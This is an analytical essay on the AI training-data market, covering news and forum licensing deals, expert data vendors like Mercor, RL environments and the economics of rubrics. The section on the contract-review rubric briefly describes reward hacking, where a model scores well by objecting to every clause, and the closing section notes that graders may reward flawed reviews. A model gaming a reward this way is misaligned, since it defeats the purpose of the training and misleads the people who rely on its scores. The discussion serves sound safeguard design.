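Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, keeps a list of news deals and quotes or summarises most of the announcements. The table combines its descriptions with reports on individual deals.

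| Deal | Reported fee | Training | Live access |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | Over $250 million for five years | Accounts differ | Yes |
| News Corp and Meta, March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive | Current articles |
| Reddit and Google, February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Yes | Yes |
| New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Yes | Summaries and short excerpts |
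| Le Monde and Perplexity, May 2025 | Not disclosed | Excluded | Yes |
| Associated Press and Anthropic, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not mentioned | Election-night data |
| Condé Nast and Meta, reported November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not known | Not known |

News Corp's agreement with OpenAI has the largest total value of any reported deal. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that value, but News Corp has never confirmed it. The deal's purpose is also uncertain. Press Gazette describes it as covering the use of articles in OpenAI's language models, while the legal scholar Matthew Sag describes it as a fee for access to paywalled articles, plus permission to summarise them in ChatGPT. The terms of News Corp's deal with Meta are clearer. Meta can use current articles in its AI products and train on the archives, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal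 with News Corp*.

Together the two deals could bring News Corp about $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. That is about 1% of its latest quarterly revenue of $2.28 billion. But Kelly says licensing income is almost pure profit, because the articles already exist. The $25 million, before tax, equals about 12% of the quarter's net income of $215 million.

Reddit's figures are more reliable because some of them come from its financial filings. Before it listed its shares in 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*. The Google contract was worth about $60 million a year and a later one with OpenAI an estimated $70 million. Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Plunges After Hours On S&P 500 Exclusion* reports that the two brought in roughly $140 million in 2025. Reddit's annual filing lists $143.7 million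 in revenue still to come from long-term contracts, mostly for content licensing, as of the end of that year. That is about one more year of revenue at the 2025 rate, which fits reports that both contracts are due for renewal in 2026.

The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, gave Amazon the right to train its own models on Times articles, recipes and sports coverage. Amazon can also show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. The Times had earlier made a $100 million arrangement with Google. Kelly thinks the Times sued OpenAI so quickly partly because it already knew from that deal what its content was worth.

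Academic publishers have sold access to large archives. Wiley signed a $23 million deal with an unnamed technology company in its 2024 financial year and then another worth $21 million. Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, gave Microsoft non-exclusive access to academic material for an initial fee of more than $10 million, with three annual payments to follow. Informa said the data would help improve the "relevance and performance of AI systems" and that the contract limited how much text an AI product could quote word for word. HarperCollins, a general book publisher, signed a deal with Microsoft in November 2024, according to J.S. Held's *AI Content Licensing Deals for Textual Works*.

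Smaller publishers often sell through a middleman, on terms that are hard to enforce. One publisher described its contract in a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. The contract lasted two years, then renewed automatically each year, and the AI company had to delete the content once its own agreement with the middleman ended. Deleting the files does not remove their influence on models already trained on them. Another publisher wrote that the buyer had promised to use the publisher's work only for learning, and wondered how anyone would check.

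Two people familiar with the matter told Digiday that Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive, mentioned a deal with Meta at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people shortly before he left the company. Neither company responded to Digiday's questions before publication. The terms may resemble those of Meta's deal with People Inc., another magazine publisher, which calls it an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", meaning that Meta pays the same however much it uses.

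Most publishers get much less than News Corp. The Financial Times reportedly receives $5 million to $10 million a year from OpenAI, and two Indian newspaper groups about $5 million and $3 million. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year.

### How much text and how much money?

Suppose a large newspaper archive holds 10 million articles averaging 1,000 tokens each:

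$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 10 \text{ billion tokens}$$

Ten billion tokens is about 0.003% of the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text, and 0.02% of the 48 trillion tokens in the largest disclosed training set. To check whether 10 billion is realistic, we can use a calculation by Sag and a colleague, who found that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. At that rate, about 47 million tokens a year, everything the paper has printed since 1851 would come to roughly 8 billion tokens.

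If each of Kelly's 99 deals supplied 10 billion tokens, they would total about 1 trillion, or 2% of the largest disclosed set. The true share is probably lower, because many of the deals cover music, pictures or live access, and some publishers sold the same archive several times. If 5,000 of the private deals supplied an average of 1 billion tokens each, they would add 5 trillion, about a tenth of the largest set, but those tokens would be spread across many buyers.

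The fees are also small compared with what labs spend on compute. A fee of $50 million a year is 0.1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Everything-PR lists 24 content partners for OpenAI. Seven have reported fees, which total at most about $170 million a year. Even if OpenAI paid the other 17 an average of $10 million each, the total would be less than 1% of its compute budget. If it kept buying from only a few publishers, OpenAI could therefore pay them several times as much without greatly changing its costs.

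OpenAI could not pay such prices for all its training text. A fee of $50 million a year for 10 billion tokens works out to half a cent per token. At that price, 48 trillion tokens would cost $240 billion a year, nearly five times OpenAI's planned compute spending. News Corp publishes dozens of newspapers, so its archive probably has more than 10 billion tokens and a lower price per token. But even at a tenth of the price, 48 trillion tokens would cost $24 billion a year.

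Sag argues that licensing cannot replace the open web. Few companies control enough text to be worth negotiating with, and even together they don't have enough. Their text is also too uniform to train a general model, which needs many kinds of writing. The argument applies to general pretraining but is weaker for a specialised model or a later training stage, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can make a large difference.

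### Quality and freshness

A small archive can be worth buying for its quality. Professional editors have already checked the text, and the publisher can supply it with dates, authors and corrections attached. The format can also be useful. Digiday notes that Condé Nast's magazines have years of structured buying guides and product recommendations, which suit AI shopping assistants. According to Digiday's *Publishers rate Big Tech's AI licensing deals*, publishers are glad that Meta is buying journalism because they think Facebook comments make poor training material, though publishers have an interest in that comparison.

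Labs also pay for unusual material. Marty Pesis, whose company Troveo sells data to AI developers, told Kelly that one developer had bought a database of dog barks.

For news, freshness matters more than the size of the archive. A year of New York Times articles is about a millionth the size of the largest disclosed training set, so adding it would barely change a model's general ability. But a model that finished training in the spring can't name the winner of an election that autumn from its training data, however large that data is. Looking up an article provides the answer in seconds, whereas training a new model takes months.

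Anthropic licensed data from the Associated Press shortly before the US midterm elections on November 3, 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). On election night, people who asked Claude for the latest polling data got current answers credited to the AP. Adweek first reported the deal, citing two unnamed people, and didn't mention the AP's archive. Reports disagree about what Anthropic bought, since Ehsan describes polling data and Everything-PR describes election results. Either would amount to very little text and would have been of little use to Anthropic a year earlier or later.

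### The move to live access

The Associated Press (AP) has been selling to AI companies for longer than almost any other news organisation, and its deals have shifted from archive text for training towards news and data for use in AI products. In July 2023 OpenAI signed a two-year deal to license part of AP's text archive to help train its models (Fortune, *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories*, 2023). In January 2025 Google agreed to take a real-time news feed for its Gemini chatbot (O'Brien, *Google signs deal with AP to deliver up-to-date news*, 2025). AP later joined a Microsoft marketplace where publishers earn money each time an AI product uses one of their articles (Digiday). In May 2026 OpenAI signed another deal with AP, for vote counts through the 2028 elections (Shopifreaks, *OpenAI strikes deal with the Associated Press*, 2026).

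Kelly's figures show the same change across the market. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training. By September 2026, training was the main emphasis in only 40% to 50% of deals. The actual decline is probably smaller, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. Kelly projects 34 live-access deals out of 36 in 2026, which implies that many contracts cover both uses. He expects training licences to continue, since people record more of the world every year.

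Live access is easier to price than training rights. When a chatbot looks up an article, its operator can log which page was fetched and whether the answer cited it, but nobody can reliably trace how much one article in a training set contributed to an answer. Publishers and AI companies can therefore agree on a fee per use for live access, while training rights usually sell for a flat sum.

Several companies now pay publishers by use. Amazon has such a deal with the British newspaper group Reach, covering its Nova model and Alexa's answers. ProRata, an AI search startup, promises publishers half of its revenue, though as far as Kelly knows it hasn't paid them yet. Everything-PR points out that pay per use favours publishers whose articles AI products retrieve most often. A publisher with a long archive and few current readers would probably earn more from a flat fee.

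Some companies that license their content want customers as well as money. Under Yelp's deal with OpenAI, someone who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can click a button in the answer to request a quote through Yelp. Kelly expects the New York Times to settle with OpenAI on similar terms, with the Times selling subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers.

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects to treating training and live access as separate markets. A chatbot can summarise today's news only because its developer trained it on huge amounts of earlier writing, much of it by the same publishers. Paying publishers only for live access therefore leaves them unpaid for that earlier writing. This is a strong argument about fairness, but it gives publishers little bargaining power over text that a lab already has, because they can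 withhold new articles much more easily than old ones.

### VerticalScope's two ways of charging

VerticalScope, a Canadian company that runs online communities, sells both kinds of access in the same agreements. On November 11, 2026, it announced that it had signed agreements with two frontier labs covering some of its communities. It didn't name the labs or disclose prices, but it described the payment terms in more detail than most sellers do.

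The agreements allow for two kinds of fee. One depends on the number of tokens that the lab accepts, and the lab may pay again for updated data. The other depends on how much VerticalScope's content contributes to AI answers, as measured by the lab. If $T$ is the number of tokens delivered, $a$ the share that the lab accepts, $p$ the price per token, $n$ the amount of use in answers and $q$ the price per use, VerticalScope earns

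$$apT + qn$$

The word "accepted" matters in a contract for forum posts because they contain many short replies, repeated questions and quotations of earlier posts, which a lab may reject. If VerticalScope delivers 1 billion tokens and a lab accepts 40%, the lab pays for 400 million. A strict quality filter would improve the lab's data and lower its bill. VerticalScope would need to know the filter's rules in advance to predict its income, and the company hasn't said whether it knows them.

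Income from the two fees would also change differently over time. VerticalScope's chief executive, Chris Goodridge, says its communities contain two decades of conversation. If an archive has grown steadily for 20 years, another year of posts adds only 5% to it. At the same price per token, licensing those new posts would earn about 5% of the first payment. Income from use in answers could continue for as long as people ask questions that the old posts answer.

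Goodridge says the agreements show that the data is among the most valuable in AI and can't be recreated. The company has an obvious reason to say so, and without prices nobody can check the claim. If its forums are readable without a login, as hobby forums usually are, the labs could have copied many of the posts with a crawler. They may be paying for a complete and well-organised copy, for legal safety, or for the right to quote posts in answers. A fee per accepted token suggests that the labs want the text for training, since a lab that only wanted to avoid a lawsuit would have less reason to count tokens.

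### What does a deal prove?

A lab may buy a licence because the data is scarce, because it wants legal safety or because it needs current facts. Most contracts serve more than one of these purposes, but some cases help to distinguish between them.

Reddit's contracts are the best evidence that labs will pay for access itself. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so, as Sag points out, it could not sue an AI company for infringing it. Google and OpenAI must therefore have been paying mainly for other benefits. One is a data interface, which is more reliable than a crawler that can stop working whenever a website changes its layout. Part of the fee may also buy legal safety, because an agreement removes the risk that Reddit will sue for breach of its terms of use.

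News deals fit the legal explanation better. News publishers are the sellers in about half of Kelly's deals, and they are among the most active plaintiffs against AI companies. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in November 2026 that the company would try to get AI companies to pay for its journalism, and that otherwise "we'll sue you". Kelly thinks OpenAI buys licences partly to reduce the risk of lawsuits and gain the goodwill of publishers it may need later.

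But the threat of a lawsuit can explain why a lab would choose live access over training rights only if live access carries its own legal risk, which Sag thinks it does. A model that has just retrieved an article may quote or closely paraphrase it, which is more likely to infringe copyright than an answer based on general knowledge from training. So even a contract for current news partly buys legal protection.

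Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press is the clearest example of a company buying current facts. In August 2026, media executives said that Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of publishers' content and that it had no plans to buy licences. It then paid for a small amount of election data for a particular night. If the reports are complete, Anthropic still hasn't bought a news archive.

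Anthropic's earlier record is also evidence that labs don't need licensed archives. It developed some of the world's most capable models without any publicly known licence from a news publisher. It could have copied articles from the open web, so this doesn't show that news text is unimportant. It may also have bought content privately, as Pesis believes it did. But OpenAI's two dozen announced deals don't seem to have given it text that a rival needed.

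The known deals are weak evidence that training text is scarce, because the archives are too small to relieve a general shortage and the growth is in contracts for current information. They are better evidence that sellers can charge for whatever they can still withhold, such as a live feed, a complete database or future articles. Private deals might look different. A lab that bought hospital notes or company records would have little reason to announce it, so the public list probably underrepresents the purchases that would be the best evidence about scarcity.

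### Selling as a group

Most publishers have never received a licensing offer. Brookings divides the market into large publishers that negotiate directly, middlemen that sell on behalf of others, and many local, specialist and non-English outlets that earn almost nothing. Collective licensing is meant to help this last group. One organisation would negotiate for thousands of members, collect the money and share it out, as similar organisations already do in music.

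The obstacle to training licences is deciding how to divide the money. ASCAP, an American organisation that licenses songs for public performance, can pay songwriters because it has data on which songs people play. Sag argues that a similar body for AI training would have no such data, so it could only divide the money equally among everyone whose writing was in the training set.

If AI companies paid $1 billion a year for a training set of 48 trillion tokens, the price would be about $21 per million tokens. A 1,000-word article would earn less than three cents and a book of 130,000 tokens about $2.70. ASCAP doesn't mail cheques for less than $100 or make direct deposits of less than $1, so under its rules the author of one article would get nothing. The 10-billion-token newspaper archive would earn about $208,000 a year, less than half a per cent of what News Corp gets from OpenAI.

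A collective could give more weight to better text, but its members would have to agree on what counts as better. Live access avoids much of this problem because AI companies can record each use. Bria, an image-generation company, has an agreement of this kind with the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association. The Alliance's 2,200 members can choose to join, and Bria gives participating publishers half the revenue, divided according to how often its business customers use each publisher's content.

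The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) is trying to make such records consistent. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News founded it in February 2026, and by October it had 80 members from more than 20 countries, according to Press Gazette. SPUR doesn't sell licences. Its technical standard, published in October, sets out how AI companies should report each stage of use, from a bot fetching a page to a reader clicking on a citation. But the standard applies only to AI companies that agree to use it, and it doesn't show what a model learned in training.

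The RSL Collective, named after its Really Simple Licensing standard, tries to negotiate on behalf of publishers. Websites that use the standard publish their terms in a form that bots can read, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. This makes licences easier to offer, but labs may still not buy them, particularly for text they can legally copy without paying.

If labs pay these collectives for training rights to ordinary articles from thousands of small publishers, they probably want a broad range of text or protection from many lawsuits. If they pay only when a chatbot cites an article, they are mainly buying live information. If a lab refused to buy anything from a large collective and its models improved just as fast, that would show it had good substitutes.

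### Renewals

Sources disagree about whether licensing prices are rising. Quartz says they are, and that publishers now have a better idea of what their data is worth. *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026), a guest article in The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that AI companies can't sustainably be the main buyers of content. News Corp's deals don't show a clear increase. In 2026, Meta agreed to pay it up to $50 million a year, about the same as OpenAI had agreed to pay two years earlier. But Meta's deal covers only American and British content, while OpenAI's also includes News Corp's Australian newspapers.

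The most important renewal under way is Reddit's. The bank Wells Fargo has forecast that new contracts with Google and OpenAI could bring Reddit $550 million a year, more than four times the current amount. But on Reddit's third-quarter earnings call, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said talks were continuing and might end without a deal, according to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*.

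Reddit's hesitation has a lot to do with advertising. Huffman thinks Google's AI answers are the main reason fewer people reach Reddit through search. Advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million in revenue that quarter, so losing visitors could cost it far more than it earns from licences. Wells Fargo estimated that the effects of AI licensing had lowered Reddit's value by about $16 billion, more than 100 times its 2025 licensing revenue. The estimate is very rough, but it helps explain why Reddit might refuse even a large increase in fees. In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed whether renewing with Google was in the company's long-term interest (IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*).

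Reddit also plans to test a version of its site that only logged-in users can read, starting in a few countries outside the United States. Huffman said one reason was to protect Reddit's data, according to Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Drops As Soft Q4 Revenue Guidance, Search Traffic Decline*. If Reddit extends this to the whole site, one of the web's largest collections of public conversation will become gated data.

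Reddit's contracts combine training with live access, and part of any fee increase could be compensation for lost visitors, so a higher fee wouldn't prove that its archive had become scarcer. Prices for academic archives would be a better test because most of the archives' value is in older work. Wiley's second deal was slightly smaller than its first, but it may have been a sale to another buyer rather than a renewal. Informa's payments from Microsoft should end in 2027. If the price rose in a renewal that covered only training access, that would be better evidence of scarcity than another large news deal.

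## Can labs pay experts to make the data they lack?

A lab that can't get a company's records can pay people who know the company's work to recreate it. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes how labs hire former employees of such companies through Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to train AI models. These people may still owe their old employer confidentiality, so they can't hand over its files, but they can show how the job is done.

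### What experts make

A lawyer who reviews contracts, for example, can sell a lab worked solutions, which are finished reviews for the model to imitate. The lawyer can also compare two of the model's reviews and pick the better one, or write a grading rubric that lists what a good review must contain.

The lawyer can also help build a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, which is simulated software where a model attempts tasks that a grader can score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs and found that labs use environments mainly for RL, but also to test models and generate worked solutions. One simulated spreadsheet program can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one.

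Demand has moved quickly towards RL. In February 2026, Scale AI said that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This figure comes from a company that sells this work. Labs that trail the leaders reportedly still prefer worked solutions, because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

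### From a lawyer's draft to a reward

Suppose a lab wants its model to review supply contracts on the buyer's behalf. A commercial lawyer writes the client's instructions, a realistic contract with hidden problems, and a rubric such as this one.

| What the grader looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| Notices that the supplier isn't liable for data breaches | 30 |
| Notices that two clauses give different notice periods | 20 |
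| Proposes wording that fixes both problems | 35 |
| Summarises the review correctly on one page | 15 |
| Objects to a clause that is fine | −10 each time |

Engineers put the contract into a copy of a document editor, along with the client's standard terms and some old emails. A second lawyer does the task without seeing the rubric, to make sure it is possible. The vendor then runs a current model on the task many times and reads the highest-scoring reviews for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the job. For example, if the rubric didn't penalize false alarms, a model could find both problems by objecting to every clause.

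During training, the model attempts the task perhaps 64 times, and a second AI model scores each attempt against the rubric. In DeepSeek's GRPO method, the training signal for an attempt with score $r_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the group and $s$ is its standard deviation. If four attempts score 30, 30, 55 and 85, the average is 50 and the signals are about −0.9, −0.9, 0.2 and 1.5. The lab adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the last attempt becomes more likely and whatever it did in the first two becomes less likely.

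If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With a pass rate $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is only 6%, so the lab would usually waste the compute. Rubrics with partial credit help because two failed attempts can still get different scores.

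### What a task costs

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack.

A cheap task can be a false economy because training on it also costs money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts:

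$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

If the lab uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400 in total. Suppose half of all $200 tasks are flawed, but only a tenth of $1,000 tasks are. Each usable task then costs $5,200, including compute, if the lab buys the $200 tasks, and about $3,800 if it buys the $1,000 tasks.

Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if labs believe this. A lab that runs its own model probably pays much less than $15 per million tokens. At a tenth of that price, compute would cost $240 per task, and the cheap tasks would be the better buy.

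### The size of the market

Mercor has the best-documented revenue. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported, citing financial documents, that the company had $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from AI developers. Mercor has told potential investors that its largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

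About two-thirds of that revenue goes to the experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子 (2026)), a summary of the same report. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier (CNA (2026)).

Most figures for its competitors are annualised run rates, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. These overstate what a growing company has earned.

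| Vendor | Revenue per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion (October 2026) | Outside estimate |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | Press report |
| Handshake | Over $1 billion | Press report |
| Micro1 | $500 million | Unnamed source |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million | The seller |
| OOAK | Over $100 million | The seller |
| AfterQuery | $100 million | Press report |

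The Mercor estimate is from Sacra, which researches private companies. The Surge figure is from Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, which cites Fast Company, and the Handshake and Micro1 figures are from Inc. Russia (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Snorkel's chief executive announced its figure in Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) covers OOAK, which sells labs real company records for training agents. The AfterQuery figure is from ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

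Together these vendors take in about $6 billion a year, and the table leaves out large sellers such as Scale AI and Turing, so DePue's estimate of roughly $7 billion across all vendors is plausible. That estimate excludes the labs' own data teams. One founder told Barber and Denain that these teams were doing substantially more of the work. DePue also expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require it to nearly double every year.

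### More than licences, much less than chips

The largest content deals by reported fee, those of News Corp, Reddit and the New York Times, are together worth about $265 million a year. The data vendors take in more than 25 times as much. Counting private licensing deals would narrow the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it.

The difference suggests that labs expect bigger gains from tasks aimed at their models' weaknesses than from more archives. It exaggerates how much more they value the tasks, though, because a lab can copy most published articles for free but has to pay a lawyer to write a new task.

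Compute costs far more than either. The vendors' $7 billion a year is less than Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In 2025 it had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $1 billion a year, six months of that spending would equal about 6% of its compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026.

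But data and compute costs look similar for a single RL task, which might cost $1,000 to buy and between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars to train on. Labs spend much more on compute overall because they also need it for pretraining, other experiments and serving customers.

Spending on experts may be catching up with spending on compute. Mercor's run rate rose about fourfold in the first ten months of 2026, while Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But one vendor's growth can't establish a trend, especially since Mercor had more business to compete for after other labs cut back their work with Scale AI.

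### Are there enough experts?

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that labs want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply. Foody was trying to attract experts and investors, and other evidence doesn't suggest a general shortage that large.

If labs were that short of experts, pay should be far above what these people earn elsewhere. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, with an average of $111 across all its experts. One doctor who works for the company says the rate matches a doctor's normal pay. Poets get $150 an hour, according to the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*.

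Mercor doesn't seem to lack applicants either, since it says it accepts only 1% to 2% of them. It counts more than five million experts in its network (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*), while Dagens PS reports just over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists. Mercor has far less work than either group could do. It says it pays out more than $4 million a day, which at $111 an hour buys about 36,000 hours, or eight-hour days for 4,500 people.

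Workers describe long stretches without tasks. Victoria, a communications expert who spoke to Bianet under a false name, found a project through one of these companies. The client cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay when workers exceeded it, and tripled the number of workers. Her paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in the final two weeks, and she spent unpaid hours refreshing the screen in case a task appeared. Deniz, who worked for the Russian company Yandex, learned by email that a two-year project with a team of 30 had ended.

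Pay is also much lower outside the expert networks. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, and some people who label data in Swedish report earning as little as €3 after a company advertised €26 or more. In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims including unpaid waiting time and invasive monitoring. That month, workers sued Mercor over a security breach that exposed their recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots. Meta paused its work with Mercor because of the breach and had not resumed it by July.

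These accounts come from a few people, and those with complaints are more likely to speak up. Even if the accounts are accurate, certain experts could still be in short supply. A lab may urgently need 200 tax lawyers for six weeks and then none, so Mercor could turn away work in one field while people in another wait for tasks.

The scarcest people may be those who can still write problems that the best models can't solve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge, writes problems that seem certain to stump every model for the next two years, then gets an answer from the latest version of ChatGPT in half an hour. Mathematicians who can no longer stump the models can still check proofs, but they can't supply the hard tasks that labs most want. DePue warns that labs are quickly running out of such tasks.

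### Quality control

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said this was the only thing limiting the company's revenue. A vendor has to make sure, for example, that its contractors don't have a chatbot write the tasks, because a lab can get those much more cheaply by itself.

The software also causes problems. A researcher at one lab complained about the many buggy website copies that developers had carelessly built with AI tools. In coding tasks, a model may find the answer in a later version of the code, where an engineer has already fixed the bug. Vendors usually need many rounds of testing to fix such flaws.

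Even in programming, one of the fields where RL has worked best (SemiAnalysis), a test can show that code works but not that it is well designed. According to ChinaTalk, vendors hire management consultants and designers to write grading rubrics for tasks such as making a good slide deck. But a rubric can reward only what its author managed to put into words, so a contract review could earn full marks and still annoy the other side so much that the deal falls through.

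Labs would need less data from experts if training a model on contracts also made it good at insurance claims. Chetan Rane of Scale AI says that skills do carry over to some extent, but that there are "fundamental limitations." The less they carry over, the more fields labs have to cover separately. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone.

### Tasks that models outgrow

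An archive of old newspapers can help train many generations of models, but an RL task is useful only until the model gets good at it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Harder tasks then become useful, since a task the model never passed may become learnable after more training. Labs therefore want tasks with a wide range of difficulty, and they have to keep buying new ones.

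Vendors try to sell each product to many customers before it loses its value. Micro1 makes a gross margin of 80% to 90% on ready-made data that it can sell to several customers. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, which is roughly what a vendor would charge if it otherwise expected four or five buyers.

Some data vendors also sell to their customers' rivals. ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese labs, and has identified at least nine that do. By buying what OpenAI and Anthropic bought, Chinese labs reportedly avoid wasting compute on bad data products. Even if a contract is exclusive, a vendor that has learned which mistakes to avoid can build a similar product faster for the next lab.

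### Can AI systems write the tasks?

AI systems can already build many coding environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, describes Scale-SWE, in which one agent sets up the software, another writes the tests, and a third writes the problem description. In CLI-Gym, agents deliberately break a working computer system, and the errors they cause are the basis for new tasks.

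*Agent-World* (2026) distinguishes two ways of simulating software. In one, an AI model generates the software's response to each action. In the other, an AI model writes a working program with a database. The program takes more work to build, but it responds consistently, so a lab can check the result with fixed rules.

*Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four methods in which an AI model turns existing tasks into new ones for command-line agents. Each method used 2.27 million to 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens, each environment costs about 34 to 43 cents, at least several hundred times less than people charge for a task. This excludes the cost of the original tasks and of running the trained model's attempts.

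AI systems can also adjust tasks as the model improves. Envs-FORGE measures how often the model passes a task and uses the result to decide how to rewrite it so that it is neither too easy nor too hard. *SPADE* (2026) also trains the AI system that designs the environments, alongside the model that attempts them. The designer's reward depends on "hint-based regret", which is roughly how much better the model could do with a hint. The designer would therefore get little reward for a task that the model can solve without help or can't solve even with a hint.

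*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) created its tasks with a set of rules, without using people or AI. The rules generate fictional worlds, documents about them, and questions whose answers the rules already determine. Models that practised searching these worlds got better at searching for real information.

The project also used two matched tests, one about real things and one about invented things. A model that relies on memory does better on the real version. Training on real data maintained or widened that gap, while training in the fictional worlds closed it. This suggests that the models trained in the fictional worlds had learned to search instead of recalling answers.

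Searching is a general skill, so a model can practise it on invented facts, but a model that practised contract law in a fictional legal system would learn the wrong law. Automated methods are therefore most useful for general skills and for programming, where labs already had plenty of tasks, and least useful in specialised fields, where they have few.

### Can AI systems grade the work?

AI models already do much of the grading, but usually with a rubric that an expert wrote. Snorkel's experts design the tasks and rubrics, and its AI systems do much of the checking. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects all useful training data to need both some human input and automation for the foreseeable future. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, though those salaries probably don't include what it pays experts by the hour.

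Both companies would lose business if labs stopped needing experts, so their predictions deserve some suspicion. Mercor's forecasts to investors, which are more revealing, show AI model developers supplying less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91% in early 2026, as it sells more to other businesses. Its sales to the labs could still rise if it grows fast enough, but the company evidently doesn't want to depend on them.

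A lab can do without the expert if something else would catch a grader's mistakes. In programming, running the code exposes many errors, whoever wrote the task. But if an AI model writes both a contract-review task and its rubric, the rubric will probably leave out problems the model tends to miss. A second model with similar training may well miss them too, and the lab would then reward reviews that overlook them. A lawyer who checked a random sample of high-scoring reviews could find such gaps in far less time than it would take to write every task.
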